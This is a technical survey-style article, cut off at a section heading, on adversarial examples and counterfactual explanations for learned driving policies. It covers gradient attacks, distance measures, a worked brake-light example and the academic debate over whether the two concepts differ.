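# Adversarial attacks and counterfactual explanations for learned driving policies

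## Background: searching for the smallest change that alters a model's output

A driving policy is a learned model that maps what a car senses, usually camera images, to a driving output such as a steering angle, a manoeuvre or a trajectory. A small change to the image can change the output. An attacker looks for such a change to make the car do the wrong thing. An engineer may look for one to understand the model, because the smallest change that would have made the car act differently is a clue to what its decision depended on. Researchers call the attacker's altered image an adversarial example and the engineer's a counterfactual explanation. The first term comes from work on the security of machine learning and the second from work on explaining automated decisions, but the same mathematical search can produce both kinds of image.

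### Driving policies and how they learn

Engineers traditionally built self-driving software as a chain of separate modules for detecting objects, predicting their movements, planning a path and controlling the wheels. An end-to-end policy replaces the chain with one system trained as a whole to turn sensor input into driving output. It may still contain recognisable parts, such as an internal map of the lanes. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as end-to-end if its training couples those parts to the final driving behaviour.

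The usual reference point is NVIDIA's steering network, described in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016). The team recorded about 72 hours of human driving with cameras behind the windshield, along with the driver's steering command at each moment. The network had nine layers and about 250,000 adjustable weights. It took in one image and returned the inverse of the turning radius, which is zero for straight ahead, negative for a left turn and positive for a right turn. Training reduced the mean squared difference between this output and the driver's command. On a typical drive in New Jersey, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns from one road to another.

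Learning by copying recorded experts is called imitation learning. Its known weakness is that errors compound. A good driver rarely strays from the lane, so the recordings contain few images of a car that has strayed, and a policy that drifts a little soon encounters scenes it never learned to handle. Bojarski's team added artificially shifted and rotated images to the training data, each paired with the steering that would bring the car back within two seconds. Later systems have used other remedies, but Guan and colleagues still list the mismatch between the situations the expert encountered and those the policy encounters as an open problem.

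What counts as a changed output depends on what the policy outputs. If it chooses a manoeuvre from a short list, the output changes when it picks a different one. A steering angle varies continuously, so researchers have to decide how many degrees make a different decision. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) sorted steering angles into three classes using a threshold σ: angles below −σ count as left, those from −σ up to but not including σ as straight, and those of σ or more as right. Most recent policies output a trajectory, a series of future positions that a separate controller turns into steering, throttle and braking. Researchers then have more kinds of change to choose from, since a changed trajectory might be slower, further to the left, or on a collision course.

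### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test runs the policy on recorded drives, where its outputs don't affect the next image, and scores how closely those outputs match the expert's actions. In a closed-loop test, each output moves the car and so determines what the camera sees next. For safety, most closed-loop tests use a simulator. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) describes Bench2Drive, a set of 220 simulated routes each built around one difficult situation, as the default closed-loop benchmark for end-to-end driving.

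The two kinds of test often disagree. Codevilla and colleagues trained a range of steering models in simulation and found that two with identical prediction error could differ dramatically in how well they drove. They suggest this is because average error does not distinguish errors that alternate between left and right, which make the car weave slightly around the correct path, from a steady bias to one side, which ends in a crash.

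Newer policies show the same gap. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares published results for seven of them and finds no significant correlation between distance from the expert's trajectory and closed-loop driving score (rank correlation −0.36, p = 0.43). UniAD had the smallest trajectory error, 0.73, and a driving score of 37.72, whereas Hydra-NeXt had an error of 0.92 and the best driving score, 65.89. An open-loop score that ignores this distance and instead rates the planned trajectory on criteria such as collisions, staying on the road and progress had a correlation of 0.90 with driving score, though across only eight policies. Some policies still ranked differently on the two scores. A very cautious one, for example, came third in the open-loop test and fifth in the closed-loop test, which penalises driving too slowly.

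Attacks have the same problem. An open-loop experiment can show that a perturbation (the difference between the original image and the changed one) altered the model's output, but usually not what would have happened to the car. If the steering angle moves by several degrees on a recorded frame, the car might still correct itself a moment later, while a much smaller shift, always to the same side, could take it off the road.

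### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took photographs that an image classifier had labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would make it give a label of their choosing. For an image x with pixel values between 0 and 1 and a chosen label l, this is the smallest perturbation r such that the classifier labels x + r as l and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. One set of altered pictures looked unchanged to the eye, but the classifier labelled them all "ostrich".

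How a perturbation is chosen matters more than its size. On handwritten digits, random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the full range of a pixel, made the images hardly readable, yet the classifier still labeled about half of them correctly. Perturbations found by the search, with a standard deviation of about 0.06, reduced its accuracy to zero. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples lie in small pockets that random sampling around an image would almost never find.

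Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple explanation for why such small changes can work. If a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, then raising pixels with positive weights by a tiny amount ε and lowering those with negative weights by ε always increases the sum. With n pixels and an average absolute weight m, the sum increases by ε·m·n. The effect grows with the number of pixels, which is large in a camera image, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They argued that neural networks, though not linear overall, behave linearly enough for this to happen. Other researchers have disputed that explanation, but the arithmetic holds for any linear model.

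### Counterfactual explanations

The other line of work began with people affected by automated decisions. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a loan applicant whom a bank turns down. A description of the bank's model, which might consist of millions of interacting numbers, would be of little use to the applicant. The bank could instead tell them that they were refused on an income of £30,000 and would have got the loan with £45,000. A counterfactual explanation like this one gives the values the model received, a nearby set of values, and the different output those would have produced.

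The idea of a "nearby" world comes from the philosophy of counterfactual statements, in which "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when B holds in the closest possible world where A holds. An income of £2 million would also have secured the loan, but it would tell the applicant almost nothing about how much income was needed. There may be several nearby worlds (one with a higher income, say, or one with fewer debts), and Wachter and her co-authors recommend offering more than one. They treat the counterfactual as a statement about the model only, so it can be true even if the model's assumptions about the world make no sense, and it requires no knowledge of what causes people to repay.

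The equivalent for a driving policy would be that the car braked but would have kept going if the light on the vehicle ahead had been dimmer.

### The shared objective

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, writes the search behind both as one formula. Among all possible inputs x′, find the one that minimises

d(x, x′) + λ · d′(f(x′), y_desired)

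Here x is the original input, such as a camera image, and x′ is the changed one. The function f is the model, so f(x′) is its output for x′, and y_desired is the desired output. The first distance, d, measures how far the changed input is from the original. The second, d′, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. The number λ (lambda) sets how much the second distance counts relative to the first. A small λ favours leaving the input almost unchanged, even if the output misses the target, while a large λ puts reaching the target first. Wachter and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly, raising λ until the output is close enough. They also start from several random points, because the search can get stuck at a solution that is the best only among those near it.

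Szegedy's team used nearly the same formula, with the multiplier on the first term instead of the second, which doesn't change the principle. Wachter and her co-authors noticed the overlap and called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", but Freiesleben and others dispute that description.

The formula leaves d open, and three choices are common:

- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. Changing every pixel by a little costs no more than changing one by the same amount.
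- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean distance: square all the changes, add them up and take the square root. One large change costs more than many small ones with the same total.
- L1 is the sum of the sizes of all changes. It favours putting the whole change where each unit has most effect and leaving everything else alone.

A fourth distance, L0, counts only how many pixels changed. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, a 2016 paper on stronger attacks, covers L0, L2 and L∞. An attacker usually fixes the largest distance allowed, called the budget and written ε.

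The choice of distance measure matters even with three variables. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, their admission test score and their race, coded as 0 or 1. They then searched for the smallest change that would bring each student's prediction to exactly average. For a student with a grade average of 3.1 and a test score of 39, using plain L2 distance lowered the grade average to 3.0, left the test score unchanged and set race to 0.3, a meaningless value. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, another student's grade average had to drop to −1.6. They also tried L1 distance, with each variable scaled by how much it normally varies and race again held to 0 or 1. This left the first student's grade average unchanged and gave a usable explanation, that the prediction would have been average with a test score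 of 34.

Even a well-chosen distance measure does not guarantee that the changed input could exist. Wachter et al. warned that altered images tend to fall slightly outside the space of real images. Later work addresses this problem with generative models.

### Two gradient methods

Searching efficiently requires knowing which way to change each pixel, and the gradient provides this. For each pixel, it gives the rate at which some quantity would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. Training computes gradients with respect to the model's weights, whereas an attack holds the weights fixed and computes gradients with respect to the image.

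The fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

1. Run the image through the model and compute the loss, a number that says how far the output is from the correct one.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to every pixel.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, plus or minus.
4. Move every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction of its sign.

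The altered image is x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL), where x is the original image, L is the loss and ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the image. The method ignores the gradient's magnitudes because the L∞ budget lets each pixel change by up to ε regardless of the others, so it makes sense to change even a pixel with a weak effect by the full ε. To aim for a particular output, the attacker computes the loss against that output and subtracts the step instead of adding it, which lowers the loss. In one demonstration, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, changed the label that a large image classifier gave a photograph.

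For a linear model one step is exact. For a neural network the gradient holds only near the starting image, and a full-size step may overshoot. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write each one as

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

The search starts from x or from a random point within the budget. At each step, it computes the gradient at the current image xₜ and changes every pixel by a small amount α. The projection Π then moves any pixel that differs from its original value by more than ε back to the edge of the allowed range. After a set number of steps, the search can restart from another random point and keep the best result.

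Mądry and colleagues ran this attack from 100,000 starting points around each of several small test images. The runs ended at different images but with very similar losses, so the researchers conjectured that no other method using only gradients would do much better. This is good evidence that the attack is strong, but it doesn't prove that a model that withstands it is safe, and the researchers acknowledge that isolated worse cases might exist.

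Both methods search for the most damaging image within a fixed budget ε, whereas the shared objective is to find the smallest change that produces a given output. One can move from the first problem to the second by lowering ε until the attack stops working.

Computing a gradient through the model requires white-box access, meaning access to its weights. With black-box access, a searcher can only submit images and observe the outputs. The searcher can estimate the gradient by brightening and darkening one pixel at a time, which takes two queries per pixel, or use an evolutionary search that keeps the best of many random variations. The searcher can also attack a substitute model and hope that the result carries over. Szegedy and colleagues found that it sometimes does. Digits altered to fool one small network also fooled a differently sized one in 20.3% of cases, while larger random noise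 never fooled the second network.

A substitute model is more useful for attacks than for explanations. An attack only has to work, but an explanation should faithfully show what the original model relies on, and the substitute may rely on something else. Freiesleben finds it odd that research on explanations has leaned towards black-box methods and research on attacks towards white-box ones, since people who explain a model often own it and attackers usually don't.

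### A worked example: the brake light

For a very simple policy, the smallest change that alters the output can be worked out by hand. One such policy takes an image of 30,040 grey pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white), multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results to get a "brake" score. The car brakes while the score is above 0. Forty of the pixels show the brake light of the car ahead and have a weight of 0.02 each, so a brighter light means a higher score. The other 30,000 show road, sky and buildings, and each has a weight of either 0.001 or -0.001. For one image the score is 0.3, so the car brakes. What is the smallest change to that image that would keep the car from braking?

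With L∞, every pixel should change by the same amount, ε, in the direction that lowers the score. The background then lowers the score by 30,000 × 0.001 × ε = 30ε and the brake light by 40 × 0.02 × ε = 0.8ε. The total must be 0.3, so ε = 0.3/30.8, or about 0.0097. On the usual scale of 255 grey levels, that is 2.5 levels per pixel across the whole image, which nobody would notice. About 97% of the effect comes from the background. The fast gradient sign method finds this change in one step, because the gradient of a linear score is the list of weights. The car stops braking with a budget of 0.0098 but not quite with 0.0097. Random changes of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.002, far less than the 0.3 needed.

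Under L1, the smallest change alters only the brake light, because each unit of change there lowers the score by 0.02, compared with 0.001 in the background. The score must fall by 0.3, so the total change needed is 0.3/0.02 = 15. Darkening each of the light's 40 pixels by 0.375, or about 96 grey levels, gives this total. If the light is fully white, so does blacking out 15 of its pixels and leaving the other 25 unchanged. Both changes have the same L1 size, so the smallest change need not be unique. In either case, a person can see that the brake light got dimmer and the car stopped braking.

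The L2 solution changes each pixel in proportion to its weight, by about 0.0065 for a background pixel and 0.13 for a brake-light pixel. This visibly darkens the lamp and adds a faint pattern everywhere else. Roughly two thirds of the effect on the score comes from the background. If both distances in the shared objective are squared, the score at the best solution is 0.3/(1 + 0.046λ), where 0.046 is the sum of the squared weights, so it approaches 0 only as λ keeps rising. At λ = 100 the score is still 0.054 and the car still brakes. At λ = 1,000 it is 0.006.

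| Distance minimised | Change per background pixel | Change per brake-light pixel | Size in L∞ | Size in L2 | Size in L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 0.0097 | 0.0097 | 0.0097 | 1.69 | 293 |
| L2 | 0.0065 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.40 | 201 |
| L1 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 2.37 | 15 |

Each row shows the change that is smallest by its own measure but not by the other two. All three rows use the same model, image and target output. Yet the first row looks like an attack, an invisible pattern that makes a car fail to respond to a brake light, while the last looks like a sensible explanation of why the car braked.

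The sensible L1 explanation is true but incomplete. The scenery carries 30 of the 30.8 units of total weight, yet someone who saw only this explanation might conclude that the policy responds to brake lights and not to the scenery. Wachter and colleagues warned more generally that a counterfactual leaving a variable unchanged is no evidence that the variable was irrelevant to the decision.

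## Whether an adversarial example and a counterfactual explanation are the same thing

In the brake-light example, changing the distance measure alone made what had looked like an attack look like an explanation. Researchers disagree about whether adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations differ, and if so, how. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to use a successful attack on a driving policy as evidence of what the policy relies on.

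### One search, two names

Wachter and colleagues briefly argue that an adversarial example and a counterfactual explanation are the same thing. DeepFool, a 2016 attack on image classifiers, defines an adversarial perturbation as the smallest change to an image that changes its classification. Under the right distance function, the changed image is also the counterfactual. People who want explanations can therefore use the attackers' optimisation methods, which work even on very large networks.

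Wachter's team adds two reservations. Standard attacks make small changes to many variables, whereas a person can only take in changes to a few. The altered images also tend to fall outside the space of real images, so they may not describe a possible world. The team considers it at least as important for a counterfactual to be possible as to be close, so they thought counterfactuals could not reliably explain image models until researchers had found a way to characterise natural images.

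Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, agree that the two are the same thing and reject both reservations. Against the first, they cite an attack that changes a single pixel, which for most images is enough to move a classifier to at least one other class. This change is visible and as sparse as possible, yet it explains nothing. Against the second, they point out that adversarial images, however contrived, can exist in the world, since attackers have printed them, photographed them with poor cameras and still fooled the classifier.

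The single-pixel example does show that sparsity isn't enough to make an explanation. The printed images are a weaker reply because, although they prove that an adversarial input can occur, Browne and Swift concede that noise with such specific properties is unlikely to arise by chance. Anyone defending a car against sabotage has to count a printed pattern as possible, but it can reasonably be left out when explaining why the car braked during ordinary driving.

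Freiesleben distinguishes model-level changes, which affect the numbers the model receives, from real-world changes, which affect the thing those numbers describe. A forger might fool a postal service's digit reader by editing an image file, but fail with a printed version because the ink, the angle and the camera alter the pixels again. A counterfactual explanation can also hold for the model but fail in the real world. An applicant who learns that earning €5,000 more would have secured a loan may need five years to get the raise, and the bank may then refuse because of the applicant's age. In the brake-light example, darkening 40 pixels is a model-level change, while dimming the actual lamp is a real-world change that would also alter its reflection on the road.

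### Inputs that mean something to people

Browne and Swift argue that the same computation yields helpful explanations in one setting and baffling errors in another because some inputs mean more to people than others. The inputs to a loan model are quantities such as income, age and debt, so an applicant can understand an explanation that cites a change to one of them, and perhaps object to it. A counterfactual showing that a hiring decision depended on race both explains the decision and discredits it. A single pixel means almost nothing, so no one learns much from hearing that a network classified an image as a building because one pixel was a certain shade of red. Browne and Swift add that explaining driving instructions in terms of pixel values would be a non sequitur.

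On this view, researchers need to find out what the units inside a network stand for and compute counterfactuals over those, and better distance measures won't help. In Browne and Swift's invented example, a network labels an image "building" because a unit that usually responds to hubcaps has an activation of 0.32. It would have labelled the image "car" if the activation had been 0.87. The evidence they had in 2020 that units stand for single concepts was mixed. Researchers had found a unit that responded to many kinds of sports ball, but also one that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

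Freiesleben objects that this can't be the whole difference, because there are attacks on meaningful inputs too. A loan applicant might find that claiming to own two more pets gets the loan approved. Other researchers have built attacks of this kind for tabular data, using experts' opinions about which fields are irrelevant to the decision. Counterfactuals made of pixels can also be readable. In one set of handwritten digits, the changed images show that the classifier tells a six from a five mainly by the line at the lower left.

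"You would have got the loan with two more pets" is a trick when the applicant uses it, but it would be a very useful explanation for the bank, which would learn that its model relies on something irrelevant. Browne and Swift can easily accept this. Their account works well as a test of whether a counterfactual explains anything to a particular audience, but less well as a definition of an attack.

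### Misclassification and closeness

Freiesleben looks for a distinction that doesn't depend on the audience or on anyone's intentions. For a model f, a distance d and an original input x, he defines four terms:

- An alternative to x is any input x′ with a different output, so f(x′) ≠ f(x).
- An ε-alternative is an alternative whose distance from x is less than ε.
- A counterfactual is an alternative at the smallest possible distance from x. Several inputs may tie.
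- An adversarial is an ε-alternative that the model misclassifies, meaning that f(x′) differs from the true label of x′.

A counterfactual explanation then presents a counterfactual in a way that a person can understand, and an adversarial example depicts an adversarial. Browne and Swift's concern therefore becomes a condition on how the result is presented.

In his main argument, he imagines a classifier of handwritten digits that correctly labels every image that has a true label. Starting from a 3, the search can still find the closest image that the classifier labels 9. That image is a counterfactual, but it isn't adversarial because it really is a 9. No other altered image can fool this classifier either. A model can have counterfactuals without having any adversarial examples, so the two terms can't mean the same thing.

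The argument shows that the two concepts are distinct, but not that their examples often differ in models that people actually build. Freiesleben's own account of image classifiers suggests that they seldom do. Training images fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, there are few classes, and images of different classes tend to lie far apart. The nearest input with a different label is therefore probably unlike anything in the training data, and the model's labels for such inputs are unreliable. The shared objective doesn't require a misclassification, but on images the search usually finds one. Errors are less common in tabular data, such as incomes and debts, because it has fewer dimensions and simpler dependencies between variables, and researchers often add constraints that keep the result near real data.

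A less important difference is how close each must be to the original input. An attacker can use any adversarial example within the budget and may prefer one well past the decision boundary, because it is more likely to fool other models too. An explanation that changes more than necessary can mislead. Suppose the closest counterfactual for a refused applicant changes only their income, and a slightly more distant one raises their income by the same amount but also changes their gender. Someone who saw only the second might conclude that gender affected the decision, even if the model ignored it.

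Later papers often simplify this view. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026), for instance, credits Freiesleben with showing that adversarial examples are the subset of counterfactual explanations that the model misclassifies. By his definitions they are a subset of the alternatives, since an adversarial example needn't be as close as possible to the original input. The paper's own method, which computes counterfactuals while a model is training, distinguishes the two differently. It counts a search result as an explanation once the model's probability for the target class passes a threshold, and it reuses unfinished results from the same search as adversarial examples.

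Another common criterion, used by Browne and Swift, is that people can't perceive an adversarial change. Freiesleben replies that this depends on what the attacker wants, and some attacks are plainly visible, such as a sticker that makes a classifier label whatever is beside it as a toaster. But imperceptibility is useful as evidence. If nobody can see a difference between x and x′, both have the same right answer, so if the output for x was right, a different output for x′ must be wrong.

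In the brake-light example, the invisible L∞ pattern leaves the scene as it was, so the car should still brake, and the image is adversarial for any budget larger than the change. It is also a counterfactual, because no smaller L∞ change stops the braking. The L1 solution visibly darkens the lamp. If the lamp still looks lit, this image is adversarial too, even though the change is easy to interpret. If the lamp looks unlit, the policy may have been right to stop braking. Which case applies depends on what the altered image shows, not on the choice of distance.

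### How similar the algorithms' results are

The definitions don't settle how much the methods used in practice differ. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal et al., 2021) compares explanation methods with attacks, first mathematically and then on data.

They began with Wachter's method, but with λ on the distance between inputs, so that a small λ puts reaching the target first. For a linear score f with a list of weights w and a target score s, write m = s − f(x) for the change in score that is needed and ‖w‖² for the sum of the squared weights. If both distances in the objective are squared, with L2 for the inputs, the best perturbation is

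δ = m · w / (‖w‖² + λ)

DeepFool's step is −f(x) · w / ‖w‖². The perturbation in Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* is c · w, where c is how heavily the attacker weights success against distance. These two perturbations and the one from Wachter's method all point in the same direction, along w, and can differ only in length. If the target score is 0, which is the decision boundary, Wachter's method approaches DeepFool's answer as λ falls to zero. Carlini and Wagner's attack gives the same answer when c = m/‖w‖². In the brake-light example, that answer is the L2 solution.

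Pawelczyk's team instead states that the methods match at λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1). Their derivation omits a factor of 1/λ, and at this value the counterfactual generally misses its target. For the brake light, where ‖w‖² is 0.046, the formula makes λ negative. Correcting the error doesn't affect their broader claim, but the methods match only in the limit.

Away from that limit, they derive upper bounds on the distance between the results. The bounds depend on the size of the gradient and on how far the original score is from the target, so inputs near the decision boundary tend to give similar results under both kinds of method. For neural networks, they derive the bounds by treating the model as linear near the input.

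The last pair of methods uses a generative model, which turns a short code into a realistic input. C-CHVAE, an explanation method, and NAE, an attack, both look for the smallest change to the code that alters the classifier's output. If they share a generative model and every feature is free to change, their objectives are identical. The distance between their results is at most L(r₁ + r₂), where L limits how much the generated input can change per unit of change in the code, and r₁ and r₂ are the distances in code space at which the two methods succeed. This bound is weak evidence that the methods are similar. Two points close to a third must be fairly close to each other, so the bound would hold for any two methods that stayed within those distances.

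The experiments are more informative. They used three datasets about people: 48,842 records for predicting whether someone earns over $50,000, 10,000 criminal defendants from COMPAS, and 1,000 German credit applications. The team trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each, and no result exceeded its bound. For the income and COMPAS data, the team also ranked the features by how each method changed them and measured how well the rankings agreed. With the neural networks, agreement depended more on whether the methods were gradient-based or generative than on whether they were called attacks or explanations. The average rank correlation was between 0.92 and 1.00 for an explanation method and an attack of the same type, and between 0.63 and 0.74 for a gradient-based method and a generative one.

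The set-up favoured agreement because the researchers let every feature change, including age and race, used L2 distance throughout and gave both generative methods the same model. People who produce explanations for loan applicants would normally forbid some of those changes. The comparison also didn't use true labels, so it can't test Freiesleben's distinction. Pawelczyk and colleagues ask whether decision makers who issue counterfactual explanations are "tricking their own models". On Freiesleben's account, they are tricking them if the changed applicant still shouldn't get the loan, which no comparison of algorithms can establish.

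### A logical duality

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, connect attacks with a different kind of explanation, a minimal set of feature values that guarantees an output whatever values the other features take. They define a counterexample as a minimal set of feature values that guarantees some other output. They prove that every explanation conflicts with every counterexample, meaning that the two give different values to at least one feature.

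*On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) includes a three-feature function that illustrates this if we give the features driving labels. Suppose a policy brakes if there is a pedestrian on the road, or if the car ahead is close and its brake light is on. Otherwise it keeps going. The decision to keep going has two explanations and two counterexamples, and each cell of the table shows the feature on which an explanation and a counterexample conflict.

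| | Counterexample: pedestrian | Counterexample: car close, light on |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation: light off, no pedestrian | pedestrian | brake light |
| Explanation: car not close, no pedestrian | pedestrian | closeness of the car |

An explanation and a counterexample must differ on at least one feature they share. If they agreed on every shared feature, some scene would match both, and the policy would have to both keep going and brake in that scene.

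*On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples* defines an adversarial example as the closest input with a different output, whether or not that output is wrong. Freiesleben would call this a counterfactual. Such an input can be found by taking the counterexample closest to the original scene and copying the remaining features from that scene.

A similar duality holds for individual scenes, which *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes from the 2019 theorem. For example, in a scene with a close car, its light off and no pedestrian, the policy would brake after either of two minimal changes, switching the light on or adding a pedestrian. A set of features that guarantees the output must include at least one feature from every such change, because otherwise someone could make the change without altering the set. Here the only minimal set, and so the only minimal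 explanation, is the light being off and the absence of a pedestrian. A complete list of minimal changes is therefore enough to work out all the minimal explanations, and vice versa. According to *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023), working from the changes is often faster than computing a minimum explanation directly. *The Pros and Cons of Adversarial Robustness* (2023) links the duality to attacks measured in L0, where a set of k features that can change the output corresponds to an adversarial example with k changed features.

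None of these results for the scene include how close the car is, although it matters. If the light came on with the car far ahead, the policy would keep going. The 2026 paper proposes a form of counterfactual that also specifies what has to stay the same. Here, the counterfactual would be that if the light were on and the car were still close, the policy would brake, with or without a pedestrian. Such a counterfactual holds for a set of scenes, whereas an attacker needs only one image that works.

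The 2019 team tested the duality on a small network that told handwritten fives from sixes. They made the images black and white and allowed changes only within a small patch. On the image of a five, the patch had 20 pixels, and keeping any one of them black guaranteed the answer "5". The only counterexample therefore made all 20 white, and the network labelled it "6". Whether that label was a mistake depends on whether the changed image still looked like a five.

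A camera image is far larger than a 20-pixel patch, and the number of explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. The algorithm also has to solve NP-hard problems repeatedly. A single attack shows only that every explanation includes at least one of the pixels it changed. If the attack changed every pixel, as L∞ attacks usually do, this provides no information. An attack that blacks out a few pixels of a brake light is much more informative.

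### Patterns that people cannot see

An invisible perturbation could still be informative if it contained something the model had learned from its data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many such perturbations do. They say image datasets contain non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label well but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not penalize it for using them.

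Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, sets out the definitions. A feature is a function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With the label y written as +1 or −1, the feature is useful if it correlates strongly with y. Its robust usefulness is

E[ inf y · f(x + δ) ], taken over all perturbations δ no larger than ε

For each image, an adversary picks the perturbation that makes the feature agree least with the label, and E averages the results over the data. A non-robust feature correlates strongly with the label until the adversary perturbs the image.

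The central experiment has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier.
2. Perturb each training image slightly so that the classifier assigns it to a chosen class. A picture of a dog might become a "cat".
3. Label the altered image with the chosen class. To a person, it is a dog with the wrong label.
4. Train a new classifier on these images alone, then test it on unaltered images with correct labels.

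The new classifier did much better than chance on the ordinary images. In one version of the experiment, the researchers chose the classes at random, so the visible content of the training images was unrelated to their labels. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, such as assigning all dogs to the class "cat", so the visible content predicted the label during training but pointed to the wrong class in the test. This suggests that the perturbations contained patterns that also occur in ordinary images of cats.

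If that is right, some attacks are faithful explanations that people can't interpret. For example, if faint background patterns accompanied braking in the drives used to train the brake-light policy, the L∞ perturbation would accurately show what the policy had learned. Freiesleben makes the related argument that a better distance measure alone won't get rid of adversarial examples, because the model hasn't learned the concepts that people use.

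The experiment drew several replies. *Robust Feature Leakage* shows that in the random version, the perturbations can carry some robust features into the new training set, which would help the second classifier and make its success less interesting. Ilyas and colleagues answer that the fixed-rule version controls for this, since the robust features there favour the wrong class. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a model on unaltered images whose labels were all wrong, and it also worked on the original test set. He regards the experiment as a special case of learning from another model's errors. His interpretation makes the result less surprising and weakens the inference from it, because success on the test set need not come from patterns added by an attack.

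Other critics deny that the account covers every attack. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that reflect quirks of a classifier rather than properties of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) makes the same distinction and calls these cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful non-robust features are. They help models trained on labelled images but lose most of their usefulness when models learn from unlabelled images, so the paper treats them as shortcuts tied to one way of training.

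An adversarial attack may exploit a pattern the model learned from the data or a blind spot in the network. Both matter when explaining the model, because both change what it does. A learned pattern should reappear on other images and in other models trained on the same recordings, whereas a blind spot may disappear when engineers retrain the network. A single successful attack doesn't show which one is responsible, so it is worth testing the same perturbation on other frames and on a retrained model before describing it as something the policy relies on.

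### Wrong outputs when several are right

Freiesleben's distinction depends on a true label, and he acknowledges that not every input has one. Experts may disagree about an image, or the image may be too unrealistic to judge. The problem is more basic in driving, where even a clear and realistic scene can have many acceptable responses. His definitions are for classifiers, though he notes that adversarial examples also exist for models that output continuous values.

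The obvious substitute for a label is the human driver's action. The policy will almost never reproduce the driver's steering angle exactly, so the test needs a tolerance. A small change in the output can then count as an error when a larger one does not. Suppose the driver steered 2° to the right, the policy chose 4° to the right on the original image, and any error up to 3° is acceptable. A perturbation that moves the output to 5.5° to the right makes it wrong, although the angle has changed by only 1.5°. A perturbation that moves it to 0.5° to the left changes the angle by 4.5°, but the output is still acceptable.

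Measuring the change from the policy's original output avoids the need for a human recording. But even if researchers agree on how large a change counts as a different output, this measurement shows only that the altered image is an ε-alternative. The original output may have been wrong, and the perturbation may have improved it. If researchers call every such change adversarial, they can no longer distinguish an attack from a counterfactual.

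For trajectories, a tolerance around the recorded drive can give absurd results. Suppose a box is in the middle of a wide lane and the driver passed it on the left, though passing on the right would have been just as safe. A trajectory straight into the box would score better than the safe route on the right because it is closer to the recorded one.

A more sensible approach replaces the true label with a set of acceptable outputs, A(x′), and counts an output as wrong only if it is outside the set. Suppose a perturbation makes a car overtake a parked van instead of waiting behind it. If the road is clear, both responses are in the set, so the altered image produces an acceptable alternative and is not adversarial. If a lorry is coming the other way, overtaking is wrong, and the image is adversarial provided the change is within the perturbation budget.

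Someone still has to specify the set. Collisions and leaving the road are easy to rule out, but it is harder to say exactly when a car is driving too cautiously or braking too late. The set may also depend on more than one frame, because a slight, steady bias to one side can be acceptable at each moment but not over a whole drive.

Driving is a hard case partly because a driving policy falls on both sides of Browne and Swift's distinction between prediction and prescription. Someone can independently check a model's prediction of what a picture shows, but when a bank uses a model to decide who gets a loan, the output is the decision and there is no independent fact for it to match. A driving policy's output likewise determines what the car does, but some of the results, such as a crash, show independently whether the output was good. Many outputs lead to neither a crash nor a clearly good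 drive, and no such check can settle whether they were right.

The policy's output should also be judged against the altered scene, which matters when the change is visible. If an image editor removes a pedestrian and the car drives on, the policy has responded correctly to a different situation, but if the editor only repaints a wall behind the pedestrian and the car drives on, the policy has made an error. Freiesleben suggests defining adversarial examples along these lines, as small changes to causally irrelevant features that alter the output. He warns that causal models may not suit individual pixels and suggests describing the scene in terms of objects instead. For driving, this definition has an advantage over one that relies on a true label, because an engineer can know that the colour of a wall shouldn't change the steering angle without knowing the correct angle.

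## Pixel attacks on networks that output a steering angle

The first attacks on steering networks altered the pixels of a recorded image and measured how far the predicted steering angle moved. Most date from 2017 to 2021 and are now historical, since newer policies plan whole trajectories. A comparison in *AD²* (2026) lists the older work as scored by angle deviation, while *AD²* itself counts traffic infractions in a simulator. The early studies are still useful because they had to define what counts as a successful attack on a model that outputs a number.

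### From classifiers to policies

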